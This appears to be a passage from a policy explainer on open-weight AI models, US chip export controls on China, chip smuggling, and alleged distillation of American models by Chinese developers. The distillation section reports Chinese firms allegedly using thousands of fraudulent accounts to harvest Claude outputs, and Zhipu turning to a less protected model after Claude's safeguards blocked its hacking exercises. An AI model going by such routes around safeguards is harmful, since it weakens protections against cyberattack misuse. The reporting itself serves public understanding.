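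The letter compares the choice the United States faces with the early days of open-source software. Its signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without training a model or paying frontier prices for every task. They say open weights also create competition among developers, cloud companies and chip makers, and let customers keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. They ask the government to give researchers and start-ups more access to computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions". They also defend distillation as a normal technique, but accept that companies may need legal protection against unlawful copying.

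On safety, the letter acknowledges that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders don't see, that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure, and that more people can find and fix weaknesses in an open model. It cites no studies for these claims. Its comparison with software also doesn't address the difficulty Amodei raised. An outsider who finds a weakness in K3 can report it, but nobody can send a correction to every existing copy.

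The list of signatories grew quickly. Google and OpenAI initially stayed out but joined over the first weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reported 235 signatories on 2 August. The version in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), from later that month, has about 270, including Amazon and SpaceX. EleutherAI, which helped run the biology filtering experiments, and Goodfire, an interpretability company, are also on it.

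Other signatories besides Nvidia and Microsoft would profit from what the letter asks for. Amazon also rents out servers, and companies such as Replit build products on models they would like to buy cheaply. The number of signatories is weak evidence of how open the industry is, since Google and OpenAI signed while keeping their best models closed.

Anthropic did not sign the letter, and David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, was among those who accused it of using safety to protect its business. In a reply published by Anthropic, Amodei rejected the letter's claims about safety but accepted several of its economic claims. He agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control, and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". This was a partial shift from a year earlier, when he had said that openness made no difference to competition.

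### Does openness prevent the concentration of power?

Some supporters of open weights care less about prices than about who controls the technology. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, told MIT Technology Review that preventing a mass concentration of power was the clearest argument for open models, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). If a handful of companies own the only capable models, those companies, or a government that controls them, can decide who may use the models, for what and at what price.

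Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, applies this to research. He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, but objects that restricting access for safety lets a few private companies decide which lines of research may go ahead. Konwinski co-founded Databricks and Perplexity, both of which signed the letter.

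In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker told Amodei that if AI is dangerous, society can either leave it to a few companies and politicians or spread it as widely as possible. Baker thought history gave little reason to trust those few (TechFeed summarises the exchange).

Amodei answered on 15 August that this was a false choice. He thinks AI tends to concentrate power regardless of the law because of scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve fairly predictably when developers train them with more computing power and data. Open weights "help some", he wrote, but they shift power towards whoever has the most computing power and chips, which by his account means roughly the frontier companies again and perhaps the hardware makers. He would rather limit those companies through institutions, with tests that are strictest for the most capable models and easier on smaller competitors.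 He pointed to SB 53, a Californian AI safety law that Anthropic supported, which he said exempts companies below a $500 million threshold.

Sacks replied that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, countered that plenty of industries do well under safety regulation.

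Whether Amodei is right about compute depends on what people want to do with a model. Publishing a frontier model's weights doesn't give anyone else the computing power to train the next one. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) contrasts the 1970s, when computers were getting smaller and spreading to more owners, with today, when AI models are getting bigger and moving into ever larger data centres. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that open models alone had not spread power widely, and cites research that identifies access to compute as the main barrier.

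Running a published model takes far less compute. K3 can run on one eight-chip server, which thousands of companies, universities and public bodies could afford. Amodei's description of where power moves is too narrow, because these organizations could use the model independently of Moonshot, Anthropic or the US government without being among "those with the most compute".

His argument is stronger for power that depends on scale. A company with 100,000 suitable chips could run 12,500 copies of K3 at once, while a university with one server could run a single copy. If AI agents do much of the work in research, business or war, the number of copies someone can run may matter more than whether they own the weights. Open weights would then protect a university's freedom to study and use a model, but would not make the university a rival to the largest companies.

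Forward Future, a newsletter about AI, agrees with Amodei that chips and data centres are the scarce resource but argues that control over them can change. Google and Amazon already design their own AI chips, which gives Nvidia some competition. Any such change would be slow, however, because building a new supply of advanced chips takes many years.

### Smaller benefits don't imply smaller risks

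People who say that openness matters less in AI than in software may mean that it brings smaller benefits or that it brings smaller risks. In 2025, Amodei argued that the benefits are smaller. He did not argue that the risks are smaller, and his four claims do little to support that idea.

Unreadable weights make it harder for the public to check a model, but an attacker can use a model without understanding it. Attackers also don't need contributions to build up over many years, because one person can remove a model's refusals and put the altered copy online for everyone else. Like customers, attackers want the best model they can get, but they may prefer a weaker model that no one monitors to a stronger one with filters and logs.

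Only the cost of hardware reduces both the benefits and the risks of openness. Someone who can't afford the hardware for K3 can't run it on a private machine, whether they are a student doing research or a lone criminal planning attacks. Well-funded groups can still run it for either purpose.

A person can also consistently believe that openness has both large benefits and large risks. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 paper with Seger as lead author, credits openness with outside scrutiny, faster progress and wider control of AI. It still concludes that the risks of some future models could outweigh those benefits, in which case developers should not release them openly, at least at first. antirez considers open weights the mildest of AI's major risks, but for reasons unrelated to their usefulness. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a frontier company,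 while its staff are testing a new model.

The size of the benefits matters when governments decide whether to restrict a release, because a restriction is justified only if the harm it prevents outweighs the benefits lost. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, argue that open weights do less for democratic control, innovation and accountability than their supporters claim. If they are right, a restriction would sacrifice less than the industry letter suggests, but governments would still need evidence that the model is dangerous.

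The partial protection from hardware costs could also fade. K3 needs 19 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each because it has 2.8 trillion weights. If developers learned to get the same abilities from a model the size of gpt-oss-120b, one chip would be enough.

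## How do chip controls limit the spread of capability, and have they worked?

Chip controls limit who may buy or rent advanced AI chips and who may buy the machines that make them. The United States introduced the main controls in October 2022 and has aimed them mostly at China, where Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek make their open-weight models.

### From chipmaking machines to models

Models generally get better as developers use more compute to train them. That compute comes from chips, and training a frontier model within a few months takes tens of thousands of them working on the same calculation. The chips have to exchange their changes to the weights after every batch of text, so they need fast connections as well as fast arithmetic. Older chips could do the job, but a developer would need far more of them and more electricity, and would lose more time while the chips waited for one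 another.

Very few companies can supply the right chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all of Nvidia's. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit next to the processor and deliver data fast enough to keep it busy. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the world's HBM, and the American company Micron makes most of the rest. TSMC prints the smallest features with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build. Memory and manufacturing capacity have struggled to keep pace with demand even without China, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

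A government that controls one of these steps can hold up all the later ones. The US government does this abroad through the foreign direct product rule. If a foreign factory makes an advanced chip with American technology, the seller needs a US licence to send it to a restricted country, even if the chip has never been in the United States. Every leading chip factory uses American equipment or software, so the rule covers the advanced chips TSMC makes in Taiwan.

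### What makes compute governable

Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or finished models because large amounts of it are detectable, access to it can be denied, it can be measured, and its supply chain is concentrated.

Large chip clusters are easier to detect than copies of a model's weights. A cluster of 100,000 leading chips draws more than 100 megawatts, as much as a sizeable town, and fills buildings that satellites can photograph, whereas someone can copy Kimi K3's weights onto a portable drive without outsiders knowing.

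A good is excludable if a seller can keep someone from having it by refusing to sell it to them. A chip can be in only one data centre at a time, whereas anyone with a file of weights can copy it.

An inspector can measure compute by counting chips and multiplying by their rated speed, so a law can set a threshold for it. The size of a weights file is a much weaker guide to what the model can do. For example, GLM-5.3 is much better at hacking than GLM-5.2, although both have the same base model.

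The supply chain for chips is concentrated in a few companies that governments can regulate. Training frontier models is fairly concentrated too, but once a model's weights are published, anyone with a copy can supply them to others.

These properties are much weaker for small quantities. One server with eight B300 chips can run Kimi K3, and nobody could detect it from satellite photographs or electricity bills. Compute controls are therefore better suited to stopping large training runs than to stopping one group from running an existing model.

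### How many chips does a training run need?

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. That is about 40 times what Kimi K3.1 Pro would have needed if Moonshot trained it on 20 trillion tokens. The number of chips is:

chips = training compute ÷ (seconds × rated speed × share of that speed achieved)

A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds. Nvidia's H100 is rated at about 10^15 FLOP per second for the kind of arithmetic used in training, and 40 per cent is a reasonable share to achieve in practice, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. So:

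5 × 10^26 ÷ (8.64 × 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 145,000 chips

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below the American limits so that it could sell it in China. Its rated speed is only 1.48 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so by the same calculation the developer would need about 980,000 chips. They would use nearly four times as much electricity as the H100s. The developer would need even more chips than that, because a cluster that size would probably not reach 40 per cent of its rated speed.

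| Chip | Rated speed, FLOP per second | Memory | Speed of reading memory | Chips for the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | About 10^15 | 80 gigabytes | 3.35 terabytes per second | 145,000 |
| H20 | 1.48 × 10^14 | 96 gigabytes | 4 terabytes per second | 980,000 |
| H200 | About 10^15 | 141 gigabytes | 4.8 terabytes per second | 145,000 |

The H20 is much better at running models than at training them. To write each new token, a chip has to read every weight in use from memory, and it does only two calculations with each one. For a single user, memory speed therefore matters more than arithmetic speed. A model with 30 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 60 gigabytes. An H100 can read those weights about 56 times a second, so it can write at most 56 tokens a second, compared with 67 for an H20.

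The H20 loses this advantage when about 40 people use the chip at once, because processing their requests together makes arithmetic speed the bottleneck. Even so, limiting only arithmetic speed hinders training much more than use, which matters a great deal when anyone can download a model that is already trained.

### Tightening the rules, 2022 to 2025

In October 2022 the United States banned the export to China of chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the purpose was to make it harder for China to develop or run AI models at scale. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, described a more military aim, which was to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to manufacture chips critical for military advantage.

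The first limits applied to chips that had both fast arithmetic and fast connections to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections and sold the resulting chips in China as the A800 and H800. A year later, BIS removed connection speed from its criteria, so the limits covered both chips. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that the 2023 rules also applied to countries in the Middle East and the overseas offices of companies headquartered in China. Nvidia then designed the H20.

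In December 2024, BIS extended its export controls further up the supply chain to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more chipmaking equipment and software, as Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes. These controls affect Chinese chip companies such as Huawei, which can design a good processor but still needs memory for it.

A Chinese company could use a front company to order a restricted AI chip from a foreign factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, and the factory might not know what it was making. To address this, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) requires such factories to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless the designer has approval or there is other evidence to the contrary.

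The same month, the Biden administration issued its most ambitious rule, the AI diffusion rule, which would have required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with easier terms for close allies. It also covered some model weights. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it later, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. At the same time, BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate US export controls.

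During the 18 months the replacement took, data centres in countries such as Singapore could buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence and rent them to Chinese companies. Reuters describes this as a gap that allowed capacity to spread.

### Selling some chips again

The Trump administration halted sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December it went further and said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds.

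In January 2026, BIS began reviewing licence applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Sellers must show that the exports won't leave American buyers short, and independent testers in the United States must examine the chips, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews.

The H200 is about as fast at arithmetic as the H100. For the training run in the example, a Chinese developer would need about 145,000 H200s instead of 980,000 H20s, so allowing the H200 was a much bigger concession than allowing the H20.

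On 19 November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that companies had applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. The approvals, from December 2025 to May 2026, were for H200s and a comparable AMD chip. If all the approved chips had been sold, they would have been enough for six of the example's training runs at the same time. About 30 per cent were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all of which the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military.

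Hardly any of the approved chips seem to have reached China, partly because China had in effect blocked H200 imports to help its own chipmakers. By May about ten companies had clearance to buy the H200, but Nvidia had delivered none, and in July a Commerce official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia said it has since stopped shipping the H200 to China, according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*.

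### The rule of November 2026

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally repealed most of the diffusion rule. It is mainly meant to control rented compute. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips.

Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre abroad now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or another country under a US arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS sets the threshold for "significant" at a total processing performance of 12 million, in one data centre or across several linked ones. A chip's total processing performance is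 its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

The training run in the example would take 760 H100s about 52 years. The much smaller run estimated for K3.1 Pro would take them about 16 months, and they could hold more than 30 copies of Kimi K3. The rule therefore blocks large training runs in rented data centres but leaves a fair amount of compute for running models.

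Data centres that already supplied more than this have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence or drop the customers. BIS also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where it sees a risk of diversion, with an exception for American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, except for approved recipients, and warns that the stricter factory rules will immediately disrupt some chip designers in friendly countries such as Israel.

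As of early December, China can't legally import Nvidia's newest chips, and it has barely received the older ones that Washington approved. Chinese companies can no longer count on renting large clusters abroad, but much depends on how the rule is enforced. It exempts some data centres used only for commercial work, and BIS will judge each application case by case. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* calls the rule a landmark but doubts whether the Commerce Department will enforce it. It also notes that the rule doesn't currently cover data centres inside the United States.

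### Smuggled chips

Smugglers buy chips or whole servers through companies that are allowed to have them, then send them on to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated with 90 per cent confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China this way by the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, whatever chips provide it. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute.

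Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 of these. The rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling, which is why the range is so wide.

In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, treats the gap as a possible sign of smuggling. It isn't proof, because customs offices often classify the same goods differently and not every server contains AI chips. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, combined Chinese government records with Southeast Asian trade and company data and found that restricted Nvidia chips were probably reaching China through university purchases as well as Southeast Asia.

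In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro Computer, including a co-founder, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. According to an indictment summarised in Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, a US officer visited a warehouse in Southeast Asia in December 2025 to check that a company still had its Nvidia servers. The officer saw dummy machines with stickers peeled from the real ones, which prosecutors say the company had sent to China.

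Only eight such officers worked worldwide in 2025, and one of them covered Southeast Asia. Mint reports that there should be 20 by the end of 2026, and 65 by the end of 2027 if Congress pays for them. These are few officers to check an industry that sells millions of chips a year, but each visit can cover a data centre with thousands of chips.

The new limits on renting could also encourage smuggling. Companies in Southeast Asia own billions of dollars' worth of chips that they bought to serve Chinese customers, and industry officials told Mint that some smaller companies may find it more profitable to disappear and send their chips to China.

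### Checking where a chip is

Software could do some of the officers' work. In the usual proposal, a computer at a known place sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the computer times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × time for the round trip ÷ 2

A chip that responds to a computer in Kuala Lumpur within ten milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away, so it can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the response but can't speed it up, so a chip in China can't appear to be in Malaysia unless someone extracts its key and puts it in another machine.

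This method shows where a chip is but not who is using it, so it would not have revealed Chinese companies renting chips in Malaysia. A smuggler could also disconnect the chips from the internet. The lost connection might prompt an inspection, but by then the chips could be in China, and nobody could switch them off remotely unless Nvidia had built in a way to do so.

Nvidia has software that can check its chips' location, which it offered as an option for about a year. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use the software, according to Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación* (2026). The software monitors more than 100,000 processors, a small fraction of those Nvidia has sold.

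Nvidia has opposed making location checks on advanced AI chips a legal requirement. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would make them compulsory and require companies to report diversion. According to Reuters, it might become part of the annual defence bill in December. A law would stop Nvidia from dropping the checks when political pressure eases, and would also apply to its competitors.

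### How short of compute is China?

The best-supported effect of the controls is that China has less computing power than it wants. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours stricter controls, estimated that China had access to the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, including chips it rented abroad. The institute put the US advantage in training compute at about 16 to 1, according to ServerNews.

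A large part of China's share still comes from American chips. Mint reports that the institute estimates 24 per cent comes from rented chips and 22 per cent from smuggled ones. If Chinese companies lost all the rented compute and nothing replaced it, the American advantage would rise from about 16 to 1 to about 21 to 1. These figures are rough. ChinaTalk's estimate of the rented share of China's compute fell from more than a third in April to about a fifth by November, after it improved its model. It estimates a higher share, about a third, for the large clusters suited to frontier training.

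Huawei can't yet make enough computing power to replace the Nvidia chips that the controls keep out of China. David Feith, testifying to Congress in June 2026, cited the Institute for Progress's estimate that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for American companies. He said Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's. Epoch AI, which doesn't campaign for the controls, put the total computing power of Huawei's 2026 chips at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's and blamed a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

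Chinese executives also complain of a shortage. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a July 2024 interview that his company's problem had never been money but the embargo on high-end chips. After the November rule, Tencent's president told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow down and updates would come later, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Alibaba's chief executive said its shortage of computing power could worsen over the next two years. A company might exaggerate a shortage to excuse a weak model or to get government support, but telling investors that products will be late can cost it money, which makes exaggeration less likely.

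It is harder to say how much of the gap is due to the controls, because Chinese AI companies earn much less than American ones and would probably have bought fewer chips even without the controls. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the combined revenue of China's six leading AI companies at about 10 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. But the 3.4 million chips in the licence applications suggest that demand was far above supply, although applicants may have asked for more than they expected to buy. If all of those chips were H200s, they would add nearly three-quarters to the Institute for Progress's estimate of China's computing power.

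### Why are Chinese models still close behind?

The evidence that the controls slowed AI development in China, as intended, is much weaker. With a sixteenth of the compute, Chinese developers were only about six and a half months behind the American frontier, according to the Institute for Progress. DeepSeek reported training V3, the base of its R1 model, on just 2,048 H800s. The Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 appeared almost four years after the first controls.

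Amodei answered this objection in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, days after R1's release. He argued that DeepSeek's low costs were roughly to be expected, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls every year. Companies spend the savings on training better models, so cheaper training doesn't reduce the demand for chips. He expected that AI better than nearly all humans at nearly everything would take millions of chips to build and could arrive by 2026 or 2027. He thought only well-enforced controls could stop China from getting those chips.

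Amodei also pointed out that DeepSeek's chips seemed to include some not yet banned, some shipped before a ban, and some probably smuggled. He argued that this mixture showed the controls were working, since a company with free access would have bought only H100s. The mixture shows that the controls made chips harder to get, but not that they made DeepSeek's models worse. Amodei's company competes with DeepSeek and buys chips from the same limited supply.

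Chinese models released after R1 are not a clean test of the controls either. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs that four Chinese laboratories had used Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips for six leading models. The laboratories could only have rented or smuggled these chips. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* similarly reports that China's top laboratories still relied on Nvidia hardware for their flagship models, especially in the intensive early stages of training. Their success therefore shows that the controls leaked, but not how well the laboratories would do under controls that worked.

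But even strict controls might not have stopped these models, because a single training run takes much less compute than a country has. If the earlier estimate for K3.1 Pro is roughly right, Moonshot could have trained it in 100 days on about 3,600 H100s. Experiments, failed runs and later training could multiply that total several times, but it would still be a tiny part of 4.6 million. To prevent a run of that size, Washington would have to find nearly every smuggled cluster and keep Chinese factories from making even a few tens of thousands of good chips.

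A shortage of compute has more effect on what a country can do at scale. A company with fewer chips can test fewer ideas, takes longer to produce each new model, and can serve fewer customers. It can't attempt a run like the one in the example without giving up a lot of other work. These limits may not show in a benchmark score, particularly when a developer can learn from its rivals' models and methods. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told a House committee in April 2026 that limits on compute and capital were among the reasons China concentrated on efficient models and on using AI in the economy.

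### Do the controls build up Huawei?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his allies argue that the controls give China's market to Huawei. If Chinese developers buy Nvidia's chips, they write software for those chips and stay dependent on an American supplier. If they can't, their money pays for Huawei's research, their engineers fix Huawei's software, and Huawei may eventually compete with Nvidia in other countries.

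Some of this is happening. Huawei could sell about $12 billion of AI chips in 2026 and hold 60 per cent of the Chinese market by the end of the year, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* (2026). DeepSeek has reportedly been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. American Affairs (2026) claims that China's chip equipment makers have also established themselves, and expects them to affect the world market dramatically by the end of the decade.

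But a company can hold a large share of a market that is short of chips and still make few of them. The memory maker CXMT has begun producing HBM3, a generation that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, can't buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so it uses older equipment that needs more steps to get similar results and produces more faults.

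Nvidia's argument also depends on whether its chips would replace Huawei's or add to them. While China is short of compute, Huawei can sell nearly everything it makes, so Nvidia's sales would mostly increase China's total compute. They would take customers from Huawei only once Huawei could meet much more of the demand. By then, competition from Nvidia might slow Huawei's growth, but China would have had years of extra compute.

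China's policy weakens the argument further. Beijing was subsidising its chip industry long before October 2022, and in 2026 it blocked most H200 imports even though Washington had approved the sales. This suggests that the Chinese government wants a domestic industry whether or not American chips are available. But the controls probably strengthened that policy. A Chinese company that has seen Washington ban, allow and halt sales of the same chip has good reason to pay more for a domestic supplier, even without orders from Beijing.

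Nvidia would earn billions from these sales, and Anthropic would benefit if Chinese competitors had fewer chips, so both companies' predictions need independent support. It is therefore more useful to work out what we should see if each side's argument is right.

### What would count against each side?

Supporters of the controls think a shortage of compute holds back Chinese AI. If they are right, stricter enforcement should make Chinese models fall further behind. ChinaTalk estimates that the November rule extends the United States' lead by six months. If Chinese developers lose their rented clusters in February 2027, can't replace them, and are still only about six months behind at the end of that year, the supporters are probably wrong about how much compute matters. Judging earlier would be unfair, because the next few models will come from training that began before the rule, and Alibaba,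 Tencent and ByteDance are thought to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips.

A steady lag would weaken their case less if enforcement failed. Chinese companies are already exploring ways to rent data centres in the United States and Europe through firms with no obvious ties to China, and BIS could grant many licences. Testing the prediction therefore requires measuring China's compute as well as its models.

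Supporters also expect Huawei to remain far behind. DeepSeek's V5 will test part of this prediction. If DeepSeek trains V5 mainly on Huawei's Ascend chips and it performs near the frontier, Chinese chips are good enough for large training runs. Huawei would still have to make enough of them. Better measures of whether the controls on chipmaking are failing are therefore Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's and the share of CXMT's memory that is usable.

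If the controls make little difference, as critics say, Chinese developers should adapt as they have before. The critics would be wrong if China's lag behind American models grew to a year or more as rented and smuggled compute declined, or if smaller companies such as Moonshot and Zhipu stopped releasing competitive models. Several American developers are holding back models or slowing their training for safety reasons, which could shorten the lag and make the controls look less effective than they are.

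Those who want to sell more chips to China predict that sales will keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia and slow Huawei down. That prediction would be wrong if Chinese companies kept moving to Huawei while they could legally buy Nvidia's chips. This seemed to be happening with the H200 in 2026, but the H200 was an older chip, subject to a 25 per cent charge and uncertain licences, so Nvidia could reasonably argue that nobody had tried its policy. Several years of predictable sales would be a fairer test, but the United States could not get the chips back if the prediction proved wrong.

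## How does capability spread despite chip controls?

A developer with far fewer chips than its rivals can still come close to the frontier, even if the leading developers publish nothing. It can train its model on a stronger model's answers, wait for better training methods that require fewer chips, or steal a rival's weights or methods. Chip controls hinder a developer catching up in these ways less than one trying to be first to reach a new level of capability.

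### Why copying takes less compute than discovering

A model without a teacher usually learns a hard skill through reinforcement learning. It attempts a problem many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Most attempts at a hard problem fail, but the developer still pays for them.

Suppose a model that uses 104 billion weights per token, as Kimi K3 does, solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts of 20,000 tokens each. Generating a token takes two FLOP per weight in use and training on one takes six, so:

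finding one solution = 1,000 × 20,000 × 2 × 104 billion ≈ 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP

training on it = 20,000 × 6 × 104 billion ≈ 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP

A developer that buys the solution from a stronger model avoids the first cost, which is over 300 times the second. Its model may also learn more from each example, because a written solution provides feedback on every token, while a practice attempt often provides only one pass-or-fail signal. The success rate in this example is invented, and models can learn something from failures, so the real saving varies a lot.

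In its January 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek compared two ways of training a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. It trained one copy by large-scale reinforcement learning and another by distillation, using about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked answers. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the first copy scored 47 per cent, the second 72.6 per cent and R1 itself 79.8 per cent. DeepSeek concluded that distillation was economical and effective, but that going beyond the existing frontier might still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

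In distillation, the developer of a student model gets only the outputs it requests from a teacher model. Toner (2026) explains in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that developers now commonly use distillation to produce training data. This lets them shorten or skip some stages of training, but they can't copy a whole model that way and still need a good base model of their own.

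### Anthropic's allegations

American companies have complained about unauthorised distillation for some time. In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported distillation campaigns in February 2026. The campaign Google described involved 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare.

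Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) makes a much larger allegation, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (each one request and its answer). Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. By September Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese developers, and most of its counts had grown.

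| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given |
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Zhipu | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, in 17 days of June and July |
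| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000, in 20 days of March and April |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count given |

Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies. Some of the Moonshot data matched the public profiles of the company's senior staff. Anthropic also says it caught MiniMax before the company released the model it was training, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release. Outsiders can't check any of this without Anthropic's logs, and Anthropic wants the government to act against these competitors. But OpenAI and Google had made similar complaints, and Toner, who works for neither, considers the evidence that Chinese companies distil American models strong.

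The allegation against Zhipu bears most directly on misuse. Anthropic says that before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu's researchers turned public data on software flaws into hacking exercises and had another American company's best model solve them. They mainly used Claude Opus 4.6 to grade the answers. Anthropic says they had first tried Claude Fable but gave up because its safeguards kept spoiling the results. If that is right, safeguards kept Zhipu from drawing on one closed model's hacking skill, but Zhipu got what it wanted from a less protected model. The account fits Zhipu's statement that GLM-5.3 improved because of later training, though Zhipu credited practice in controlled environments.

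### The dispute over Kimi K3

On 22 July 2026, a week after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Donald Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop it. *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Kratsios also accused Moonshot of building an internal platform to switch between ways of reaching American models, and of acquiring servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips. A day earlier, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said that the government would consider sanctions for such theft.

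The Chinese embassy in Washington called the charges "entirely unfounded", according to Business Today's *US claims China's Moonshot AI used Anthropic's Fable 5*. GZERO Media reported that Moonshot also denied them. The most specific reply came from a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, who argued in a personal post that the accusation would mean Moonshot had trained a new frontier model in a record 15 days, because Fable went public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes him and AI experts who called the accusation political or reckless. They said the government had not justified it and that copyright doesn't cover a model's output.

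Fifteen days is much too short to train a model with 2.8 trillion weights from scratch. Xian's argument makes it unlikely that most of K3's ability came from Fable. But Moonshot could still have used Fable, because a developer can add a teacher model's answers in the last stage of training, and Fable had also been available for part of June, before Anthropic switched it off. The argument doesn't apply to older Claude models, which Moonshot could have used for months.

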